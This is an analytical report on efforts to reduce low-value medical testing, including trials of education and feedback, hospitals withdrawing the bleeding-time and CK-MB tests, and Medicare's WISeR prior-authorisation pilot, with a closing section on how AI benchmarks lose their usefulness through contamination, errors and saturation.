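Owning a scanner has by far the largest effect on an individual doctor's testing, and the evidence is fairly good because GAO followed the same doctors over time. But relatively few doctors own scanners, whereas liability applies to almost every American doctor, though it affects each decision much less. If the military result held for hospitals generally, 5% of inpatient spending would far exceed the $109 million that GAO attributed to self-referral. That is a big assumption, since the researchers call their own evidence suggestive.

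Ownership aside, payment seems to affect what follows a test more than whether the patient has one. Doctors in the veterans' system ordered low-value tests freely even though they earned no fee for them, and the cascade after a PSA test was about four-fifths as large as under Medicare. The measured effect of the law is too small to explain why some hospitals test almost nobody before cataract surgery and others nearly everybody, especially since federal law and payment are the same across the veterans' system. Local habits and colleagues' expectations, which the interviews in Canada described, are more likely to explain most of that variation.

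Money and the law can make testing habits harder to change. A surgeon who keeps ordering electrocardiograms pays nothing for them, the internist who performs them earns about $50 each, and both feel safer from lawsuits. Removing only the fee would not give the surgeon a reason to stop ordering them.

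## Randomised trials of ways to reduce low-value testing

Hospitals and insurers have mostly used four tools to try to change what doctors order. Provider education means meetings or printed guidance for clinicians. Audit and feedback means counting each doctor's orders and showing the doctor the figures, often beside those of colleagues. Decision support puts advice into the computer system, for example as an alert that appears when a doctor orders a discouraged test. Patient education gives patients a leaflet or a guide for discussing the choice with their doctor.

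Most studies of hospital programmes based on the Choosing Wisely lists had no control group. Randomised trials of the same tools have one, but they have other problems.

### Randomising practices instead of patients

A trial of these tools can't easily randomise patients, because a doctor who has learned to order fewer X-rays will also apply that lesson to patients in the control group. Randomising doctors helps, but they may pass the advice to colleagues in the control group. Many researchers therefore randomise whole practices or hospital wards, known as clusters. *Randomized controlled trials in de-implementation research* (Raudasoja, Falkenbach and colleagues, 2022) found 227 randomised trials of ways to reduce low-value care, 145 of which used clusters.

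Cluster trials need more patients, because patients at the same practice tend to receive similar care. The number needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster and r is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in care that lies between clusters. Suppose 24 practices contribute 100 patients each and r is 0.05. The design effect is then about 6, so the 2,400 patients provide only as much information as about 400 individually randomised ones. Recruiting 1,000 patients from each practice would raise the equivalent number only to about 470, so the trial needs more practices.

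The 145 cluster trials had a median of 24 clusters, and researchers allowed for correlation within clusters when planning the sample size in only 50 of them. Raudasoja and colleagues warn that trials with fewer than about 30 clusters are more prone to false positives. They also judged 60% of all 227 trials to be at high risk of bias from missing data. Researchers reported at least some of the reduction they wanted in 82% of the trials, but that figure probably overstates the true success rate.

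### The 140 trials in primary care

The same group later reviewed trials from primary care in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025). They identified 140, with a median follow-up of 287 days, but could pool only 69. Another 43 did not report enough data, and there were too few comparable trials to pool the other 28.

Most of this evidence is about prescribing. Seventy-five trials aimed to reduce antibiotic use and 42 aimed to reduce the use of other drugs, while 17 targeted imaging and 15 laboratory tests.

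The table compares each approach with doing nothing. An odds ratio below 1 means less low-value care.

| Approach | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider education | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | Low |
| Provider education and decision support | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | Very low |
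| Provider education with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | Moderate |
| Patient education | 4 | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | Low |
| Patient and provider education | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | Low |
| Patient and provider education with decision support | 3 | 0.61 (0.36 to 1.04) | Low |
| Patient and provider education with audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | Low |

Provider education with audit and feedback has the best support. The combinations that include patients have lower odds ratios, but these come from 18 trials in total, and their intervals overlap those of the other approaches. Few trials compared two approaches directly, so the table is a poor guide to which is best.

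*Engaging patients in de-implementation interventions to reduce low-value clinical care* (Sypes, de Grood and colleagues, 2020) provides some support for involving patients. In its pooled randomised trials, patients whose doctors used leaflets or shared decision-making tools were 26% less likely to receive the low-value care. Only five of its 22 studies concerned diagnostic tests, and all five reported reductions, ranging from 7.5% to 40.7%. In the 2025 review, the four trials of patient education alone had a median follow-up of 24 days, too short to show a lasting change.

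The effect of education with feedback varies a lot around its average. Raudasoja and colleagues estimate that the odds ratio in a new setting would fall between 0.41 and 1.30. If effects vary between settings as their model assumes, about 13% of such programmes would have no effect or would increase low-value care.

The result also depends on how researchers randomised. For education with feedback, the odds ratio was 0.65 in cluster trials but 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15), or no effect, in trials that randomised individuals. Advice leaking to the control group could explain part of the gap, but it would hide the effect completely only if the control group improved as much as the intervention group. Small cluster trials may have exaggerated the benefit, or feedback may work better when a whole practice receives it. The trials don't show which explanation is right, and the review gives the comparison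 low credibility. More intensive programmes also did better than less intensive ones (odds ratios of 0.59 and 0.82), and the review considers this difference more credible.

### What an odds ratio of 0.73 means

The odds of having a test are the share of patients who have it divided by the share who don't. An odds ratio multiplies those odds, so its effect on the number of patients tested depends on the starting point:

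new share = OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p)

An odds ratio below 1 means a smaller proportional fall in testing when more patients were tested beforehand. If 20% of patients have a test, the odds are 0.25. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 0.73 gives 0.18, which corresponds to 15% of patients, so testing falls by almost a quarter. If 80% have the test, the odds are 4. Multiplying by 0.73 gives 2.92, which corresponds to just over 74%, so testing falls by only about a fourteenth.

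An odds ratio of 0.73 lowers a testing rate by at most eight percentage points, whatever the starting rate. In 2011, 53% of Medicare cataract patients had a preoperative test, and that odds ratio would reduce the share to about 45%.

Raudasoja and colleagues report that education with feedback produces a 23% relative reduction on average, which is correct only if about a fifth of patients receive the care to begin with. They also report an absolute reduction of seven percentage points, which would require a starting rate of a third or more. The two figures are evidently based on different starting rates, and neither applies to a test that nearly everyone has.

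*A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes six health systems that received money and expert support, educated their clinicians and sent them report cards based on insurance claims. Compared with 12 other systems, the share of patients who received any of nine low-value services fell by 1.1 percentage points, a relative fall of 10.4%. These figures imply that about 10.6% of patients received such care before the programme. At that rate, the estimated odds ratio of 0.73 would predict a fall of 2.6 points.

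The programme therefore achieved less than half of what the trials would suggest. It was much larger than most of them, with participating organisations covering more than four million patients and 7,000 clinicians (WVTF, *Cardinal Conversation*, 2026). The six systems had agreed to take part, so they may have been keener than the comparison systems to cut waste, in which case the 1.1 points would overestimate the programme's effect.

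### Evidence about tests and scans

Few of the primary-care trials were about tests, so the other evidence has to come from broader collections that include weaker studies. *Effectiveness of de-implementation of low-value healthcare practices* (Kien, Daxenbichler and colleagues, 2024) summarised 46 systematic reviews, 12 of them on laboratory tests, imaging or both. Programmes reduced antibiotic and opioid use in most of the reviews on those drugs, but the results for tests were less consistent.

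The largest review of laboratory testing covered 109 studies and found a median relative reduction of 22%. The reduction was 16.5% in studies with a control group observed over the same period and 24.9% in studies without one. Some of the reduction in the uncontrolled studies would probably have happened anyway.

Imaging for low back pain has proved harder to reduce. Across six randomised trials, the combined odds ratio for imaging was 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) with programmes to reduce it, compared with no programme or only distributing guidelines. If half of patients were having scans, an effect of that size would lower the share to about 47%, but the interval includes no effect.

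The reviews suggest that changing how a clinic works may succeed more often than teaching its doctors. In studies of CT scanning in emergency departments, changes to workflow or equipment produced a statistically significant reduction in scanning in 25 of 30 cases, compared with 10 of 23 for decision support and 5 of 14 for education. All four studies that offered doctors a different test in place of the CT scan found a reduction, though replacing one test with another doesn't necessarily reduce testing overall.

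These counts are weak evidence for ranking the methods. They record only whether each result was statistically significant, which depends on the size of the study as well as the size of the effect, and Kien and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the differences between methods. A more recent review that they cite included only randomised trials and found no differences. Some of the success of workflow changes also has little to do with dropping tests, because the category includes adding a quick blood test to check whether a patient needs antibiotics.

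Changes to the computer system that don't interrupt the doctor look promising for similar reasons. Examples include removing a test from the default order or showing its drawbacks on screen. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed 24 such changes in hospitals and found that 19 improved care, but only one of the 18 studies it covered had a low risk of bias.

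Improvements seen in a pilot can disappear in a randomised trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes prompts meant to help clinicians follow Choosing Wisely advice when treating older people with diabetes. Adherence improved by about five percentage points at the two clinics that tried the prompts first, but the randomised trial that followed found no effect.

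### Alerts before cataract surgery

*Effect of Electronic Behavioral Nudges on Low-Value Preoperative Testing* (Sarkisian, Villaflores and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised trial of alerts meant to reduce testing before cataract surgery at UCLA Health, a large health system in Los Angeles. Physicians who evaluate patients before surgery were randomised to usual care or to one of three alerts. Each alert interrupted the physician's work and cited professional societies' advice against routine testing. One emphasised that the tests don't make surgery safer, another the cost to the patient, and the third the psychological stress that tests can cause. The registered protocol, *Pragmatic Trial of an Electronic Health Record/Behavioral Economics Intervention* (2021), predicted that the alerts would reduce orders.

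Of the 776 physicians randomised, 229 saw at least one eligible patient during the trial. They had 1,045 such visits, fewer than five each on average. The researchers compared testing in the year before each physician's first eligible visit with testing in the year after it.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three alerts | 83% | 79% |
| Usual care | 84% | 82% |

Testing fell by four points with the alerts and by two points without them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.34).

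An odds ratio of 0.68 suggests a much larger effect than a difference of two percentage points. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.89. Part of the gap probably arises because the statistical model estimates the change for an individual physician. When physicians differ as widely as these did, that estimate is further from 1 than the odds ratio for the group as a whole.

The trial's confidence interval is too wide to show whether alerts work. For a physician who would otherwise test 82% of patients, it is consistent with testing anywhere from 61% to 86% with an alert. The interval also includes 0.73, the average for education with feedback in primary care, so alerts could be just as effective and this trial would probably have missed it. The result does make it unlikely that alerts alone could end the practice, since most patients would still be tested even at the favourable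 end of the interval.

Some secondary results were more encouraging. Physicians cancelled 16% of orders after seeing an alert, and those shown the alert about psychological stress ordered fewer blood counts (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.75) and fewer electrocardiograms (0.42, 0.21 to 0.83).

Sarkisian and colleagues planned these analyses in advance, which makes them more credible than patterns noticed afterwards. But the trial had three alerts and several types of test, which allow many comparisons. If there were four types of test, there would be 12 comparisons, and the chance of at least one reaching the reported P value of 0.01 would be about 11% even if the alerts did nothing. The two positive results are also not fully independent, because physicians often order blood counts and electrocardiograms together. The cancelled orders are hard to interpret too, because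 the main outcome counted any test, so a patient whose physician cancelled the electrocardiogram but kept the blood count would still count as tested.

The alerts may also have reached the wrong person, since the physician doing the evaluation may be ordering the tests for the eye clinic or the anaesthetist. The paper proposes combining the stress alert with changes to workflow or payment.

Cutting a rate from 83% to 79% is also a modest aim for tests already known to be useless. Almost all of the 227 trials in the 2022 review aimed to reduce a practice, and none aimed to abandon one altogether.

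### Whether reductions last and whether they are safe

Few researchers have followed these programmes for long. Of the 46 reviews that Kien and colleagues summarised, only six reported any results beyond 12 months. Of the 140 primary-care trials, seven measured the effect both before and after one year. The effect was similar at both times in four of them, larger early on in two, and larger later in one. There is no sign here that reductions quickly disappear, but seven trials can't show what happens after feedback stops or the staff change.

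Evidence about harm is just as limited. Doctors who cut back on tests might also skip some that patients need. Only 14 of the primary-care trials measured patients' health, and none found that it got worse. Half of these 14 counted repeat consultations or emergency visits, which stayed the same or fell slightly. Another 17 measured whether patients still received appropriate care, which may have declined in one trial. In the 2022 review, which also covered hospitals, appropriate care declined in two of the 34 trials that measured it.

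Most trials couldn't have detected such a decline. In 122 of the 140, researchers measured the total volume of care, which combines useless tests and prescriptions with necessary ones. A programme that reduced both kinds equally would look like a success. The Virginia programme reported no increase in adverse events, which is more reassuring than the same result from a small trial, but a rise in a rare complication could still go unnoticed among so many other events.

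A hospital that cuts routine testing before cataract surgery can rely on the original trials for evidence that this is safe. When no such trials exist for a test, a programme to reduce its use may be the first chance to find out whether patients are worse off without it, but few programmes have measured that.

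## Tests withdrawn by decision

In nearly all the trials of education, feedback and alerts, doctors could still order the test. Without having to persuade doctors first, a laboratory can remove that choice by no longer performing the test, and an insurer can discourage orders by no longer paying for them.

### The bleeding-time test

To measure bleeding time, a technician makes a small cut in the patient's forearm, blots it at intervals and times how long the bleeding lasts. *Advances in Platelet-Dysfunction Diagnostic Technologies* gives a normal range of two to seven minutes for the most common method. Surgeons ordered the test before operations to find patients who might bleed heavily.

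The evidence for that use was poor. *Point-of-Care Testing in Patients with Hereditary Disorders of Primary Hemostasis* cites an extensive 1990 review by Rodgers and Levin, who found no evidence that the bleeding time test could accurately predict bleeding. In *The preoperative bleeding time test*, Gewirtz, Kottke-Marchant and Miller called for hospitals to stop using it routinely before surgery, because too few patients with a long bleeding time went on to bleed. They thought it could still help doctors assess patients with a history of bleeding.

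Fritsma Factor, a question-and-answer site for laboratory staff, reports that laboratories had trouble convincing surgeons to stop ordering the test, though surgeons were more comfortable once they could read the evidence. But a laboratory can withdraw the test without the surgeons' agreement. One specialist on the site says their institution stopped offering it in 1999.

Lehman, Blaylock and colleagues (2001), in *Discontinuation of the Bleeding Time Test without Detectable Adverse Clinical Impact*, examined what happened after the University of Utah's hospital dropped the test. Nobody had previously reported how patients fared after such a decision. Most comparisons were between the five months before the withdrawal and the five months after it. Transfusions of platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, did not increase, and doses of a drug that helps blood to clot fell from 24 to 10.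 Doctors ordered a more elaborate platelet test nine times in each period, so they had not switched to it. Bleeding after major surgery, tracked from 12 months before the withdrawal to five months after it, did not increase significantly. The doctors interviewed said they had not postponed procedures or seen more bleeding.

The numbers were too small to rule out a modest rise in a rare complication, and the researchers had no comparison hospital. The result is reassuring mostly when combined with the earlier research. If the test could not identify the patients who would bleed, there was little reason to expect more bleeding without it.

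Van Cott and Laposata (2001) reported in *Bleeding Time*, a laboratory handbook entry, that use of the bleeding time test was declining and that some institutions had eliminated it. According to *Hemostatic Testing in Critically Ill Infants and Children*, its use around surgery has since largely disappeared. A few hospitals kept it for other purposes. *Association of the bleeding time test with aspects of traumatic brain injury* describes an intensive care unit that routinely measured bleeding time in head-injury patients who took blood-thinning drugs or might have a bleeding disorder.

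### CK-MB and troponin

Damaged heart muscle releases the enzyme CK-MB and the protein troponin into the blood. Doctors long used CK-MB to diagnose heart attacks, but troponin is the better marker. In 2014 the main American heart organisations recommended troponin over CK-MB. *Role of Creatine Kinase in the Troponin Era*, a systematic review, found no published evidence that the enzyme test helped to diagnose the less obvious type of heart attack when troponin was negative.

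Doctors kept ordering both tests after the national recommendation. Sahadeo, Dym and colleagues (2021), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied a large emergency department on Long Island, New York, where doctors ordered CK-MB alongside 84% of troponin tests in the second half of 2017, three years after the recommendation.

In April 2018 the department adopted its own guideline, which limited CK-MB testing to patients with severe kidney failure and patients with a known or suspected heart attack in the previous two weeks. Troponin is often high in severe kidney failure even when the heart is not newly injured. After a heart attack, troponin can stay high for up to two weeks, while CK-MB returns to normal within days, so a raised CK-MB suggests a new attack.

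| Orders in six months | July–December 2017 | July–December 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK-MB | 7,421 | 831 | −89% |
| Troponin | 8,694 | 10,354 | +19% |
| Both tests together | 16,115 | 11,185 | −31% |

CK-MB testing fell much more than testing overall. In June 2018 the department had also switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which produced many borderline results. Its rules required doctors to repeat the test after a borderline result. The net saving was only about $12,700 a year, since each CK-MB test cost the hospital about a dollar.

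The evidence on safety is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Sahadeo and colleagues reviewed 506 patients with negative troponin but raised CK-MB. Seven of them (1.4%) were diagnosed with a heart attack, unstable angina or newly discovered coronary disease, and none of the seven died within 30 days.

These 506 patients almost certainly come from before the restriction, although the paper's discussion places them after it. They make up 6.9% of the 7,335 patients who had both tests in 2017, whereas only 736 patients had both in the later period. The review therefore estimates what doctors might have missed without CK-MB, and doesn't count heart attacks that they missed after the change. The researchers also followed ordering for only a few months, so doctors could have gone back to ordering CK-MB afterwards.

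A department can also keep a test available but make doctors give a reason for ordering it. *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* cites a before-and-after study of a heart department that did this. Orders for several common blood tests fell by more than 70%, with no reported rise in deaths or serious adverse events.

### A Dutch insurer that did not refuse to pay

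An insurer can affect many hospitals at once, but it may prefer to start by giving them information. In *Trends in Low-Value Care Following a Payer-Initiated Audit and Feedback Intervention*, de Weerdt, Koolman and colleagues (2026) studied a large Dutch insurer that began telling hospitals in 2016 how often they provided treatments it considered low-value. The insurer gave the figures to each hospital's sales department during the yearly contract negotiations but attached no payment terms to them.

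The researchers analysed claims from 70 hospitals from 2017 to 2022, excluding 2020 because of the pandemic. They followed seven treatments, including knee arthroscopy, shoulder surgery and injections for low back pain, but no tests. Low-value treatments fell from about 0.36% of the hospitals' claims to 0.31%, a relative fall of 14%.

Within the total, injections and similar procedures for back pain rose from 9,199 to 13,506, while the other six treatments together fell by two-thirds, from 9,491 to 3,116. The insurer changed its definition of low-value care for five of the seven treatments during the study. This may explain some of the fall, though the researchers think the effect was minimal.

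It is doubtful that the feedback caused the fall. Every hospital received it, and the researchers had no data from before it started. They reasoned that hospitals would take more notice of an insurer that covered more of their patients, but the decline was slightly weaker where the insurer's share was larger. The researchers also don't know whether the sales departments passed the figures on to doctors.

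The study's more interesting comparison is between payment contracts. Besides fee-for-service without a spending limit, the insurer used three others:

- **Gradual tariff:** the price changes once spending passes a set level.
- **Cost ceiling:** the insurer pays for each episode up to a fixed total.
- **Global budget:** the hospital receives a set sum, however much care it provides.

Low-value care declined fastest under global budgets, where the odds ratio for the yearly trend, relative to fee-for-service, was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). Under cost ceilings the odds ratio was 1.11 (1.08 to 1.14), so low-value care became more common. De Weerdt and colleagues suggest that hospitals with a ceiling try to reach or slightly exceed it, because falling short would weaken their position in the next negotiation.

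These effects are smaller than they look. The researchers scaled each contract by the insurer's share of the hospital's patients, so the odds ratio of 0.94 appears to describe a hospital where this insurer covers every patient. At the average share of about 30%, it would be about 0.98 a year. Hospitals also negotiated their contracts, so those that accepted a global budget may have differed from the rest. Only six still had one in 2022. The researchers also couldn't see whether hospitals with a global budget cut useful care as well.

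### Section 4105 of the Affordable Care Act

The US health secretary has a stronger power than the Dutch insurer used. Section 4105 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act lets the secretary stop Medicare paying for preventive services that the Preventive Services Task Force has graded D, meaning it recommends against them. Yet Medicare still paid for such services from 2018 to 2020, including prostate cancer blood tests for men of 70 or over, electrocardiograms to screen for heart disease and checks for narrowed neck arteries in people without symptoms.

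Kim and Fendrick estimate that ending payment for five D-rated services would save about $2.6 billion a year. That figure includes patients' own payments, so Medicare would save somewhat less. They also warn that doctors might order other services instead.

The power covers only preventive services, so it is poorly suited to blood tests that a clinic orders before cataract surgery. For low-value preoperative evaluations, Kim and Fendrick suggest prior authorisation, which requires doctors to seek the insurer's approval before providing a service.

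### WISeR, Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Private insurers often require prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare rarely did until January 2026, when it began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2025) lists procedures and devices such as nerve stimulators, epidural steroid injections and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Only one entry, on impotence, mentions diagnosis, so the pilot provides only indirect evidence about withdrawing tests.

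Private companies review the requests, using artificial intelligence and other software to check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A doctor can resubmit a rejected request any number of times. A doctor who doesn't ask in advance can still provide the service, but one of the companies reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

The first results came out in October 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Relative to the other states, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services that did not require approval did not change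 significantly. The new rule is therefore a more likely cause of the declines than a general drop in care.

Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. An added wait of two to six weeks would delay between 8% and 23% of a half-year's procedures until after June without preventing any. If the other states had similar delays, waiting alone could explain the whole fall. Figures for the rest of 2026 will help show whether the missing procedures took place later.

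The companies' performance makes long delays plausible. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Ohio contractor missed an extended deadline for its online portal. By March the agency had written to four of the six companies, and those whose replies are public mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care.

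Critics also object to how CMS pays the companies, which receive a share of the spending they avert. Suppose a company keeps a share s of a fee F, and w is the chance that the doctor later gets the claim paid by resubmitting or appealing. The average payment for rejecting a request is then

s × F × (1 − w)

and the payment for approving it is zero. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims recover their costs whatever they decide. CMS tries to offset the incentive by requiring a clinician to review every denial, reducing payments to companies that score poorly on quality, and withholding payment for a case when the patient wins an appeal.

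The formula also suggests that this kind of contract suits expensive services better than cheap tests. The average price of a skin substitute, a covering for wounds that don't heal, was $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. If s were 10% and w were one half, rejecting a claim for that amount would earn the company $1,060. Rejecting a claim for a $29 blood test would earn it $1.45, probably less than the clinician's review would cost. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the services in the pilot, although WISeR covers them only where a local coverage rule exists.

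### Removal compared with persuasion

| Decision | Change in use | Period | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital stops offering bleeding time | To zero there | At once | No rise in transfusions or significant rise in bleeding |
| An emergency department restricts CK-MB | −89% | Within a year | Few likely missed diagnoses |
| A heart department asks for reasons | More than −70% | Not given | No serious harm reported |
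| Medicare requires approval (WISeR) | −15% to −19.5% | Six months | Not yet known |
| A Dutch insurer sends feedback | −14%, without a control group | Five years | Not measured |

The CK-MB restriction reduced testing far more than persuasion usually does. An odds ratio of 0.73, the average for education with feedback in primary care, would have lowered the share of troponin orders accompanied by CK-MB from 84% to about 80%. After the restriction, the share was 7%. But doctors could still order the test under the local guideline, so the restriction was not entirely different from persuasion. The department's agreement on a replacement probably mattered as well as its authority.

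The comparison is also biased in favour of removal. Education and feedback were tested in randomised trials, many of which failed, whereas the laboratory studies compared one department with its own past. Hospitals whose withdrawals went badly had less reason to publish. Bleeding time had lost its scientific support and CK-MB had a better replacement, so both were easy to withdraw. But publication bias alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 84% to 7%.

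Removal works quickly after the decision, but the decision can take years. The institution described on Fritsma Factor withdrew bleeding time nine years after the 1990 review of the test. The Long Island department restricted CK-MB four years after the national recommendation. Medicare has had the power to stop paying for D-rated services since 2010.

### Blocked tests, substitutes and political reversal

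A laboratory can safely stop offering a test only if almost nobody needs it. The bleeding time test nearly met that condition, but blood counts don't, because hospitals that should stop ordering them before cataract surgery still need them for patients with anaemia or an infection. Limiting blood counts requires a rule that separates these patients, and the rule will sometimes block a useful test.

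The two exceptions for CK-MB show how hard it is to write and enforce such a rule. Kidney failure is easy to check because the guideline defined it by a laboratory result. A suspected recent heart attack depends on the doctor's judgement, so a doctor who wanted the test could use that exception to justify it. In the second half of 2018, 763 of the 831 remaining CK-MB orders fell outside the kidney exception. Some were for patients with a recent heart attack, but Sahadeo and colleagues did not count how many.

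Payers are in a weaker position because they usually see only the codes on a claim, and doctors can change the codes. They can ask for medical records, as WISeR does, but then hospitals have to supply them. The Washington hospitals said in the survey that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. CMS plans to exempt doctors whose requests are usually approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reports that a doctor would need approval for 90% of at least ten requests, whereas early figures from Texas showed that only 62% of requests succeeded at first. The exemption would reduce the burden on careful doctors, but other doctors' patients would still have to wait.

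Doctors may also replace a withdrawn test with another that has the same weakness. University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics' *Bleeding Time (Standardized Ivy)* reports that its laboratory now screens platelet function with an automated analyser, which spares patients the cut. But *Hemostatic Testing in Critically Ill Infants and Children* reports that many other platelet tests also fail to predict bleeding in surgery unless the result is grossly abnormal. If surgeons routinely order the analyser's test before operations, the useless practice may be continuing with a new device.

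Elected officials can also overturn a payer's decision, especially when patients notice delays. In May 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it. In June a House committee voted to bar federal money for the pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). In July the Senate declined, 46 to 50, to take up a resolution to repeal it. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines and that some lawmakers believe the pilot is delaying care.

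The House committee's ban did not become law, and a stopgap spending law left the pilot running until at least 11 December. Democrats, who led the attempt to repeal the pilot, take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects another short extension of federal funding into early 2027, and expects the Senate committee to release the health spending bill among its last, if at all. If the extension contains no ban, the pilot can continue into the new Congress. CMS still plans to add services to the pilot, according to internal documents cited by TechTarget.

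## How AI evaluations stop being informative

A hospital laboratory can stop the use of a useless test by refusing to perform it. Nobody has that power over most AI benchmarks, because anyone can download the questions. Developers can keep reporting scores on a benchmark after its creators have given up on it.

### Who runs the tests and who relies on them

Developers run benchmarks on each new model and publish the scores in technical reports and model cards, which describe what the model can do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 of these documents, released by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025.

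Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A low score on these tests is reassuring, and developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's AI Act as one of several laws that are making benchmarks a standard tool for judging risk.

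A researcher comparing two methods, a company choosing a model, a developer deciding on a release and an official assessing a danger may therefore all see the same score. A benchmark that is useless to one of them can still help another.

### Five kinds of failure

A benchmark becomes inaccurate when its answers leak into the training data, because a model may then recall them and get a score that overstates its ability. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found duplicates in the training images for up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular collections of labelled pictures.

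Faulty questions also make a benchmark inaccurate, and can raise or lower scores. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which found errors in 6.49% of the questions. If every error were a wrong answer in the key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, plus any lucky matches with the key. Models stuck at 93% would seem to have more room to improve than they did. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the model would have to give many of the same wrong answers as the key.

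Outdated assumptions affect accuracy in a less obvious way, because a score can correctly record how a model did on the questions while people infer the wrong ability from it. In one common test, the model has to find a single fact hidden in a long text, but San Joaquin and colleagues point out that systems that search documents for real users often have to find several facts and reason about them.

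A saturated evaluation can still be accurate. If five models each answer 97% of the questions correctly, all five scores may be right, but they no longer show which model is best. They are still enough for someone who only needs a model that scores above 90%. Likewise, a dangerous-capability test that every new model passes still indicates danger, but it can't show whether the latest model is more dangerous than the one before.

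The remaining failure is a result that changes no decision, much like a medical test that lacks clinical utility. This can happen even when a benchmark has sound questions, no leaks and scores that clearly separate the models. For example, if a company will buy whichever model its existing software supplier offers, even a perfect ranking of the models is useless to it.

### The study of 60 language-model benchmarks

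Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can achieve on it. If the models are indistinguishable but the scores are not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation, they compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n ]

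saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. R compares the gap between the two models with the gap that chance could produce, and the index approaches 1 as the gap between the models disappears. The usual formula for chance variation divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. A benchmark with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20.

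They counted an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level and 14 of those reached 0.9.

An invented benchmark with 400 questions shows how to read these figures.

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Index, dividing by √n | Index, dividing by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.96 | 0.41 |

The index is higher for the harder benchmark because chance variation is larger for scores near the middle of the scale. The formula treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure whether scores are near the actual ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. Their 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that have stagnated, and the headline finding that nearly half are saturated probably overstates how many the models have mastered.

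The choice of divisor also affects which of the study's five categories a benchmark falls into. When the researchers divided by n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they ignored the number of questions altogether, 23% did. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

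Age and the number of questions were the characteristics most consistently associated with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all the characteristics together. They excluded benchmarks without up-to-date scores for several models. This would have removed old benchmarks that everyone had already abandoned, so the study may understate the effect of age.

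Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Part of this association comes from how the index is calculated, because its allowance for chance shrinks as the number of questions grows. Even so, a longer test can detect smaller differences between models.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping questions private prevented saturation, and they advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps. Popularity, measured by citations, made no clear difference after the researchers accounted for age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which is more promising, though Akhtar and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of expert writing from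 that of age.

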